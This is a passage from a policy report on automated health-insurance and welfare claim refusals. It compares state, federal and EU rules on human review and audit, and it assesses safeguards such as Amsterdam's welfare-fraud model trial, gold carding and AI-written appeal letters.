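KFF reports that Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect a reviewer's automated system at any time. California also opens these tools to inspection. At least 25 states have issued guidance based on a model bulletin from NAIC, the regulators' association. Under this guidance, they can ask insurers for test results and audits, including those of outside vendors.

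The table applies each design to failures described earlier, on the generous assumption that the law covered the payer concerned.

| Failure | No refusal by AI alone | Clinician must decide | Disclosure of AI use | Audit by the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches | Doubtful, since a doctor signed | Yes, if the law makes the doctor read the record | No | Yes, from time and access logs |
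| naviHealth set coordinators targets based on the forecast | No, since a medical director refused | No | No | Yes, if the regulator asks for staff targets |
| Arkansas's formula fixed home-care hours | Yes | Yes | Partly, but it would not reveal coding faults | Yes, if someone recalculates the results |
| A review company raises its approval threshold | No | No | No | Yes, from a log of changes |

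Audit does best because it alone lets someone outside the company see how the tool and the company's staff work together. But the "yes" answers depend on a regulator that knows what to ask for and has enough staff to review what it receives. Texas permits its commissioner to inspect these systems, which is a weaker guarantee than requiring annual inspections.

### A signature in seconds

Suppose an insurer's software marks 50 claims for refusal, and a doctor signs all of them in ten seconds. The insurer will say that a doctor made every decision. A regulator could reply that the doctor added nothing, so each decision still rested solely on the software. The judge in the Cigna case took a similar view of the company's promise that a medical director would decide. But he was interpreting the wording of a plan at an early stage of the case, and he knew the average review time only because someone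 had leaked it.

In *Deadly Denials*, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a human to sign off on decisions AI proposes. A doctor can meet such a requirement without opening a file.

California's wording is stronger because a doctor can't consider a patient's history without seeing it. Arizona's "individually review" seems to rule out reviewing claims in batches, but perhaps not opening 50 files for ten seconds each. Indiana has the clearest test, in a 2026 law on the narrower problem of downcoding, where an insurer replaces a doctor's billing code with a cheaper one. An automated system cannot downcode a claim on medical necessity grounds unless a person reviews the member's medical record, which an inspector can check from an access log.

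A minimum review time would be even easier to check, but a doctor could leave each file open for three minutes while doing something else. Neither test would have caught naviHealth's targets, which applied to the coordinators, not the doctors who signed the refusals.

### Europe's test: does the decider "draw strongly" on the score?

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also uses the troublesome word "solely." It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that right in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness.

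A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the company only outlined its method, calling the details a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also saw that SCHUFA's argument would leave the applicant with nobody to ask, because SCHUFA could say it had not made the decision and the lender could say it did not know how the score worked.

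This test depends on how closely outcomes follow the tool, so a signature does not settle it. Benton, the hypothetical office that refused 99% of the people its tool marked for refusal and 1% of the rest, would very probably be drawing strongly on the tool. Ashford, which refused 80% and 20%, would be harder to classify. The court did not set a threshold, and an outsider would need an office's records to calculate these rates.

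The judgment does not ban such scores. An organization may still decide automatically if a contract makes it necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards permits it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and in 2025 the same court ruled that a company can't refuse to provide it simply by invoking a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the person's right to it against the company's interest in secrecy. In Idaho, people whose care budgets fell had to sue before the state disclosed its formula.

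The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and health care, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. For private health insurance, the Act lists only AI used for risk assessment and pricing as high-risk. The duties therefore seem not to apply to a tool that a purely private insurer uses to review claims, even if it works exactly like nH Predict. The Act is also not meant to cover software that only applies rules written by people, so it probably excludes a point table like Arkansas's and the averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

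Where the Act does apply, an organization must choose people with the training and authority to oversee the system. They must be able to override it, and its design must help them stay aware of automation bias. Public bodies must assess the system's effects on people's rights before they start using it, and a person it harms can ask for an explanation. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, and the Parliament and the member governments have backed that date.

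### The people these laws miss

Four neighbours in Phoenix might need the same back injection, but different rules would govern a refusal for each of them. The first bought her plan on the marketplace, so Arizona's law requires a medical director to review any refusal individually. The second works for a large company that pays its employees' claims itself. ERISA, the federal law on employer plans, generally exempts such self-funded plans from state insurance law and gives her only a "full and fair" review. The Labor Department has not explained what that means when software is involved. The third is in Medicare Advantage, where the CMS rule applies and displaces state standards. The fourth has Original Medicare, where the WISeR pilot requires a clinician to confirm each refusal.

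The second neighbour is in the largest group. InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* estimates that state laws reach about 90 million people and miss 156 million in employer plans. The 156 million figure is too high because it includes people in plans that employers buy from an insurer, which state laws do reach. But most covered workers are in self-funded plans, which state laws don't reach. If two-thirds of the 156 million are in self-funded plans, state laws miss about 100 million people.

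These laws also tend not to cover decisions based on something other than medical necessity, such as whether a plan excludes a service. Few would cover software like Tennessee's, which ends people's eligibility. Federal rules for Medicaid managed care require a person with appropriate expertise to make each refusal, but they don't address automation.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these actions is a statute. The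 National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot override state laws, though it accepts that the threat of a federal lawsuit puts pressure on states. Colorado replaced its general AI law with a weaker one in May while suits from the Justice Department and the company xAI were pending. Other states kept legislating, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

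Congress could displace state laws, and the effect would depend on the bill's wording. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bipartisan House bill, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave alone state rules for deployers, the organizations that use AI.

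An insurer that buys a review tool is a deployer, so most state laws on refusals would survive the House bill. An insurer that builds its own tool is arguably a developer too, and could use that argument to challenge a state's audit requirement, the most useful kind of rule. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed in November to let state laws stand if they are more protective. Democrats take over the House in January, which makes that version more likely in the House. For now, the state laws on refusals remain in force.

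### Enforcement and refusal rates since 2024

CMS can fine a Medicare Advantage company, restrict its business or end its contract. It first tested compliance with the 2024 rule in that year's audits, as WilmerHale's *2024 CMS Audit and Enforcement Report* (2025) notes, and 20 of those audits covered only utilization management. CMS's report on its 2025 audits described recurring problems with prior authorization and appeals. But its penalties totaled about $1.54 million, according to the American Hospital Association, and most were for failures involving patients' charges and payments. CVS calculated that denying requests for care in inpatient facilities saved it more than $660 million in 2018, over 400 times the penalty total.

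CMS's *Response to comments (60-day)*, which covers its new audit procedure, records complaints that plans still break the 2024 rule, along with requests for fines and more openness about the consequences. Some of those complaints presumably come from hospitals and nursing homes, which lose money when plans deny coverage. CMS does not appear to have penalized any plan specifically for letting an algorithm decide, and no state appears to have fined an insurer under the new AI laws.

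The clearest federal action came from the Labor Department, under rules that don't mention AI. According to KFF, the department alleged that a large company that administers employers' plans had refused claims automatically and in bulk, without judging medical necessity in each case. The company agreed to a settlement that set up a fund to compensate members. The case shows that an agency that investigates can apply an old requirement of individual review to automated refusals, even in self-funded plans.

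Refusals did not fall after the 2024 rule took effect. Medicare Advantage plans refused 7.7% of prior authorization requests in 2024, up from 6.4% in 2023 and 7.4% in 2022. The 2024 figure comes from KFF and also appears in AHA's *Health Plan Accountability Update* (2026). UnitedHealthcare's refusal rates for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals did fall between 2022 and June 2024. These numbers are a poor test of the rule because plans keep changing which services need approval, no comparable group of plans was exempt, and the rule could have made refusals better founded without making them less common. The numbers also don't separate out stays that a plan approved and then cut short, which CMS's guidance addresses most directly.

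### What insurers object to

Insurers' most concrete objection to having doctors review each refusal by hand is cost, which is also the reason PxDx's developer gave for not doing it. At an assumed $150 an hour, five minutes of a doctor's time costs $12.50, or about $3.75 million for the 300,000 claims that Cigna refused in two months. Cigna expected to save roughly $135 for each nerve test it refused, so review would still have been worthwhile for those tests. For cheaper services it might not be, and the insurer would then pay some claims it should have refused, with employers and members bearing the cost. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical refusals of prior authorization, which makes it harder for them to argue that a law requiring this is unaffordable.

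A second worry is that waiting for a doctor will delay decisions. But the state laws described here generally let insurers approve requests automatically, and at the rates KFF found, large Medicare Advantage insurers approve 88% of standard requests. An insurer that is short of doctors near the seven-day limit can approve the doubtful cases. The greater risk is that it will refuse them for missing documents, which a regulator can watch for by counting refusals by reason.

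Insurers have a better case against duplicated rules. A company that sells plans in 20 states may face 20 definitions of AI and several kinds of notice. The White House makes the same argument for a national standard. But the core duties overlap considerably. An insurer would satisfy the human-review requirement in most of these states if a clinician read the patient's record before every refusal on medical grounds and wrote down a reason specific to that patient. The notices and reports would still vary, which adds real expense with little benefit to patients.

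A federal minimum that states could add to would reduce duplication and also cover self-funded plans, which states cannot regulate. The Labor Department could begin without Congress by issuing guidance that a "full and fair" review requires someone to read the patient's record before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary.

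## Which safeguards should a buyer or agency build in?

Regulators rarely inspect these tools, so much of a patient's protection depends on the payer's decisions when buying and deploying one. Payers have seldom measured whether their precautions change who gets refused. The clearest evidence comes from Amsterdam, which tested a welfare-fraud model on real applications and dropped it, and from American insurers that exempted some doctors from prior authorization.

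### Before purchase: deciding what to check

A payer should first ask whether a service needs review at all. *Association of Formulary Prior Authorization Policies With Buprenorphine-Naloxone Prescriptions* examined Medicare plans' rules for a drug that treats opioid addiction. Removing prior authorization was associated with about $49 more drug spending per plan per year, about $479 less spending on other care, and roughly a quarter fewer hospital admissions. The estimates are rough, and the fall in other spending could be as small as $21, which is less than the added drug spending. Still, a payer considering software to screen these prescriptions has reason to consider dropping the screening instead.

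In June 2025, dozens of insurers signed a six-part pledge that included requiring approval for fewer services. A year later, KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* reported that the trade group AHIP had counted 6.5 million fewer prior authorizations, a drop of 11%. According to Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (2026), the figures come from a survey of member companies, which also found a drop of more than 15% in Medicare Advantage.

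It isn't clear how much of this reduction has happened yet. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Health Plans Reduce Prior Authorization, Support Continuity of Care* describes the 11% as already achieved, but two months later, in slides for state regulators, AHIP and BCBSA (2026) said insurers' efforts "will result in" it during 2026. The numbers are also hard to reconcile with KFF's count of nearly 53 million Medicare Advantage decisions in 2024. A 15% fall from that count would be about 8 million, more than the total reduction for all markets, so the survey probably covers fewer plans or fewer kinds of request.

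AHIP has not specified which services plans dropped from prior authorization, so outsiders can't tell how many refusals this prevented. The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* objects that each insurer had to make cuts only "as appropriate" for its market, which lets it set its own goal. The head of CMS had spoken of public dashboards to track progress, but KFF Health News found that none existed.

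An insurer can also refuse payment after treatment instead of refusing approval beforehand. Independent Health approved Jocelyn Austin's stay at an addiction treatment centre, then refused to pay, and the centre billed her more than $12,000. The insurer says that the services differed from those it had authorized and that the records did not support the bill. A payer that wants outsiders to believe it has cut back on prior authorization should list each service that no longer requires it, with the previous year's requests and refusals, and then track refusals after treatment.

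### In the contract: limits on use and on pay

The contract should list prohibited uses of the output. "Advisory only" is too vague, since UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a planning aid and its coordinators still use it to help set review dates. For a length-of-stay forecast, the payer could allow staff to use it to arrange equipment and home care, but not to schedule a review, support a denial or evaluate an employee. The vendor can enforce part of this by hiding the projected discharge date from anyone who decides coverage.

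Such a clause is easy to write, though the payer gives up any savings that came from the banned uses. The clause is worthless unless someone checks compliance, so the contract should also entitle the payer and its regulator to a log of who opened each forecast and when. It should also bar the vendor from treating the formula as a trade secret when a patient asks for it. Idaho made that claim to people whose care budgets had fallen.

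Neither the vendor's fee nor anyone's bonus should depend on refusals or on matching the forecast. A flat fee avoids this but rewards careless approvals, so the payer can hold back part of it, perhaps 15%, until outside clinicians have reread a sample of approvals and refusals. The payer can then deduct the same amount for a wrong approval as for a wrong refusal. This arrangement shifts some risk from the vendor to the payer, which owes the fee even if the reviews save nothing.

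Managers can easily create an incentive to refuse without rewarding refusals directly. Cigna's scorecards counted cases cleared, and refusing was the quickest way to clear a case. A speed target is safe only if approving takes no longer than refusing.

### Before launch: Amsterdam's two tests

Amsterdam wanted software to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. An investigation could involve bank statements, interviews and a home visit, so the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the resulting model, Smart Check, using code and data that the city disclosed. Smart Check scored each applicant using 15 pieces of information and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

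The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model, scaled to 1,000 people in each group.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

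The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often, yet a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Both measures are reasonable definitions of fairness, but if the groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating, narrowing one gap tends to widen the other. The city chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation harms the person. It changed the weights of Western and non-Western applicants in the training data, and most of that gap disappeared.

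From June to August 2023, the model screened every new application, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations than the old process, but the share that found a problem barely improved. The city shelved the model in late November.

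The cut-off was probably too low. More than half the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

The first test exposed a bias before it affected anyone, and the results of the second led the city to stop. But the model replaced the old screening during the live pilot, so the city could not compare the two methods on the same applications. Some applicants also went through investigations they would have avoided if the test had not affected real decisions.

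A payer can avoid both problems by letting staff decide as before while the software scores the same cases without showing them the results. If staff and software disagree on 90 of 1,000 requests, independent clinicians can read those 90 files to see which was right. They should also read perhaps 50 files on which staff and software agreed, since both can be wrong. The payer pays for both methods for several months, and testing can be expensive. Amsterdam invested "a vast amount of time and money" in its project, according to an account published by the Pulitzer Center. The payer must also choose its measure of success in advance, because Amsterdam's first results could have supported a complaint from either group.

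### In daily use: automatic approvals and system failures

If software can only approve, its direct mistakes cost the payer money instead of denying someone care. Such software can still increase refusals indirectly, as eviCore's adjustable threshold could. The payer should set the threshold in writing and log every change with a reason.

Reviewers may also lean towards refusing if they know that their queue contains only requests the software did not approve. The payer can mix 50 requests that the software would have approved into every 200 that it would not. Reviewers then can't assume that a request is doubtful, and the payer learns how many of the 50 they refuse. However, those 50 patients wait longer for a decision.

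When the system fails, the payer should approve requests by default. Suppose a plan gets 500 requests a day and normally refuses 8%. If it approves everything during a one-day outage, it approves about 40 requests it would otherwise have refused. At $1,000 each, those approvals would cost at most $40,000, and the expense gives the plan a reason to prevent the next failure.

Doctors in Ohio still complained of long waits for tracking numbers after Innovaccer turned to automatic approvals. An approval by default must therefore produce a usable authorization, and the contract should count a late answer as a failure. A benefits programme should likewise continue coverage while an employee looks for a missing record.

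### Gold carding

Gold carding exempts doctors from prior authorization if an insurer has approved nearly all their past requests. At least ten states require it, according to MDedge's *State-Mandated ‘Gold Card’ Programs to Ease Prior Authorization Burdens Offer Little Relief*. In Texas, a doctor qualifies separately for each service and each insurer. The Texas Department of Insurance's *FAQ on preauthorization exemptions* sets the threshold at five or more requests in the evaluation period, with at least 90% approved.

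Only 3% of Texas providers qualified under the original 2021 law, probably in part because many doctors don't request the same service from the same insurer five times in six months, the original period. Chance also matters, because a doctor with exactly five requests needs all five approved to reach 90%. If her requests are normally approved 92% of the time, all five will be approved only about two times in three. A 2025 law extended the period to a year and made insurers count requests to their affiliates.

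In Vermont, no provider in Cigna's *HB 960 Gold Carding Pilot* (2023) met the criteria for exemption, but Blue Cross Vermont exempted some providers from needing approval for scans. Teachout (2024), who handles Blue Cross Vermont's government relations, told legislators that the exempted providers ordered more scans on average than before, and more than other providers. Individual changes ranged from a 90% fall to a 600% rise, which suggests that some providers' scan counts were very small (going from one scan to seven is a 600% rise). The figures come from the insurer itself and don't show whether patients needed the extra scans.

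Insurers warn that weaker review will raise premiums. A Texas insurers' representative cited studies that estimated an increase of 5.6% to 16.7%, but those studies covered restrictions on prior authorization in general, not exemptions for 3% of providers. In Vermont, two insurers sought increases of about 0.9% to cover a broader reform law. Vermont Medical Society and HealthFirst (2024) objected that the calculations were redacted or confidential.

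Insurers decide who qualifies for an exemption, and Texas monitors them mainly through complaints. In the Texas Medical Association's *Shielding the Gold Card Law*, one doctor said that no insurer had contacted his practice about an exemption. The Texas Department of Insurance has since proposed a rule to make insurers' yearly figures public.

Even a generous exemption scheme would do little for the patients most at risk of refusal. If an insurer approves 95 of a doctor's 100 requests, exempting her prevents only five refusals. The patients with the highest refusal rates see other doctors, who don't qualify for the exemption.

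### Monitoring reviewers and refusals

A payer can measure the software's influence by having reviewers record their own view before the output appears. If reviewers initially approve 170 of 200 requests but finally approve 140, the payer can reread the files where they changed their minds. The payer can measure this influence even if seeing the output before or after recording a view makes no difference to accuracy, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues. At a minute each, recording views on 200 files takes more than three hours. Reviewers in a hurry may enter the same answer every time, so the payer should also require them to enter one fact from the patient's chart.

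CMS already has a second contractor review samples of decisions in Original Medicare's prior authorization and similar programmes. CMS's *Prior Authorization and Pre-Claim Review Program Stats for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports very high agreement with the original decisions. But most of the decisions are approvals, so a high overall rate can hide mistakes among the refusals. The last column of the table below shows the worst case, in which every disagreement concerns a refusal, assuming that each sample has the same share of refusals as its programme.

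| Service | Decisions reread | Agreement | Largest possible share of refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital outpatient services | 2,304 | 99.5% | 2% |
| Repeated ambulance rides | 707 | 96.3% | 13% |
| Home health care | 697 | 97.7% | 73% |

The home-health sample would contain only about 22 refusals, and the second contractor disagreed with 16 decisions. Most of those 16 may well have been approvals, but the published figure doesn't separate approvals from refusals. A payer needs a separate random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

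Rereading 400 files would cost $40,000, assuming $100 a file. The clinicians also need the full chart, because CMS found that missing documents are the most common reason appeals succeed. The payer must then reverse the wrong refusals it finds, because measuring the error rate doesn't by itself get patients care.

Alarms can catch sudden changes between these samples. If a plan normally refuses 12% of 1,000 monthly requests, chance alone will rarely push the rate above 15%, so the plan should explain any higher rate. For a clinic with 50 requests a month, chance can easily move the rate between about 3% and 21%, so the plan needs to combine several months of data. If the override rate drops towards zero, the plan should run a test with planted errors.

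The plan should compare each month's figures with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous month's. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, but the average rise was only half a percentage point a month. An alarm triggered only by monthly jumps might never have gone off. Some payers also lack the necessary records. Teachout told Vermont legislators that Blue Cross could not track whether it later approved a service it had first denied.

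### When someone objects

A notice should state the facts the payer relied on and what would change the decision. For the woman with the broken hip, it might read: "On March 3 your therapist recorded that you climbed 12 stairs alone. If this is wrong, you can ask the therapist for a corrected note." If the payer also used a forecast or a score, the notice should give the number and explain how it affected the decision.

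The main burden is reprogramming the templates and making reviewers record usable facts. But a payer can still fill the notice with statements that apply to everyone. KFF Health News quotes Mike Gartner, who runs an organization that helps patients fight denials, as saying that insurers' letters often contain "inconsistent and contradictory information". Clear notices also leave the tool itself unchanged, as they did in Arkansas.

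Continuing benefits until a hearing protects people more directly, because they keep their care while the payer finds out whether its decision was wrong. Suppose an agency cuts a man's home care from 32 hours a week to 20 and his appeal takes 60 days. At $18 an hour, continuing the other 12 hours costs about $1,850. The agency loses that money if the cut was right. But if it stops those hours during the appeal and the cut was wrong, nobody can later give him the help he missed with washing and eating.

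Short deadlines weaken the protection of continued benefits during an appeal, as TennCare's 20-day limit did. Arkansas's settlement is better because benefits continue automatically during a timely appeal. This safeguard can't help first-time applicants, who have no benefits to continue. Private insurers can offer a limited version. When Blue Cross Vermont refuses to cover a drug that a new member already takes, it allows up to 14 more days' supply, which may run out before the appeal ends.

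Independent review helps only the people whose cases reach a reviewer, and few people appeal. A plan could instead automatically send every refusal of a nursing-facility stay to an outside reviewer. At an assumed $200 a review, reviewing 120 refusals would cost $24,000. If the reviewer reversed 30 of them and each stay cost $16,000, the plan would also pay $480,000 for care that it owed. Paying for that care is probably a bigger obstacle to adopting automatic review than paying the reviewers.

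A reviewer who depends on the payer for work may hesitate to rule against it. Texas has a useful model in its gold-card disputes, where the insurer pays for the review but the Texas Department of Insurance assigns the reviewer at random. The doctor keeps any existing exemption until the review ends. In coverage disputes, the reviewer should be able to get records directly from the patient's doctor, since the payer's file may still lack documents that were missing when the payer made its original decision.

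### Software that writes appeals

In a survey described in *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?* (Shryock, 2026), most respondents abandoned care after a delay or denial, although nearly half of those who appealed won. *AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) reports that several businesses and nonprofits now offer AI tools to help patients get claims paid. One nonprofit, Counterforce Health, writes free appeal letters and sends copies to state regulators, according to *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* (PYMNTS).

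Language models often write good prior authorization letters. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three models on 45 scenarios. Their letters averaged more than 97% on the clinical scoring but left out administrative details that payers require. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, only one of 29 letters contained a false statement, but six lacked the correct diagnosis codes. A program that matches codes could reject a request with the wrong code, however strong the letter's argument.

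Whether the tools win more appeals is unknown. CareYaya advertises that Counterforce had a success rate above 70% during testing. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) describes a Bloomberg analysis that found patients win about half their appeals without any particular tool. The difference could come entirely from who uses the tool. If strong appeals succeed 80% of the time and weak ones 20%, an equal mix wins 50%, but if five in six users have strong cases, they win 70% even if the tool's letters make no difference.

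Individual successes are just as hard to interpret. A woman named Reisen won her third appeal with an 11-page letter from Counterforce, according to iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025). Her insurer said a reviewer had overlooked her diagnosis and that AI had not influenced its final decision. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) notes that some reviewers pay little attention to the letters.

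The tools may do more good by getting people to appeal at all. A payer could test this by offering one to a random half of the people it refuses and comparing how many in each half eventually get care. It should budget for the extra appeals and have a person answer them, because if software writes both the appeal and the reply, the patient may only get a faster refusal.

### When to stop

Amsterdam presented Smart Check as a trial, and the tool's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register said the city would decide after the pilot whether the method was better for residents. A payer should go further and set numerical stopping conditions before launch. It might suspend the tool if more than 5% of sampled refusals are wrong, or if the vendor can't explain a faulty result within a week. Someone who did not choose the tool should decide whether it has met those conditions, because the managers who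 bought it have a reason to keep adjusting it instead of suspending it.

The payer also needs a fallback method. Arkansas said it had none when a judge barred its formula, and new applicants had to wait. Keeping trained assessors and an approved manual procedure costs money every year, but it lets an agency stop using the tool without delaying benefits.

In the table, "untested" means that the payers in these cases have not published a comparison of refusals with and without the safeguard.

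| Verdict | Safeguard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to work | Trial before full launch | Amsterdam found bias and poor performance and dropped the model. This is one city, and it did not run both methods side by side in the live pilot |
| Shown to work | Benefits continued until a hearing | People keep their care while they wait, but new applicants gain nothing |
| Plausible but untested | Written limits on use | They could stop a forecast from becoming a deadline if someone checks the logs |
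| Plausible but untested | No pay or targets tied to refusals or the forecast | This removes a known incentive, but flat fees create a different one |
| Plausible but untested | Automatic approvals only, with a fixed threshold | Software can't refuse anyone, but reviewers may refuse more of what remains |
| Plausible but untested | Approval when the system fails | Innovaccer did this in Ohio, where doctors still reported long waits |
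| Plausible but untested | Reviewer's view recorded first | It reveals the tool's influence, but one trial found no gain from the order |
| Plausible but untested | Notices with facts and factors | They make mistakes easier to contest but do not correct the tool |
| Plausible but untested | Automatic independent review | It would reach people who never appeal, at the cost of the care they are owed |
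| Plausible but untested | Rereading uncontested refusals | CMS rereads decisions, but its published agreement rates do not separate out refusals |
| Plausible but untested | Alarms on override and refusal rates | They can catch sudden changes, but miss slow ones without a fixed baseline |
| Plausible but untested | AI-written appeals | The letters score well, but nobody has compared similar patients with and without them |
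| Tried and found weak | Gold carding | Few doctors qualified in Texas and none in Cigna's pilot, and it misses the patients refused most often |
| Tried and found weak | Voluntary pledge to cut prior authorization | Insurers report 11% fewer requests but not which services they dropped, and nobody enforces the pledge |
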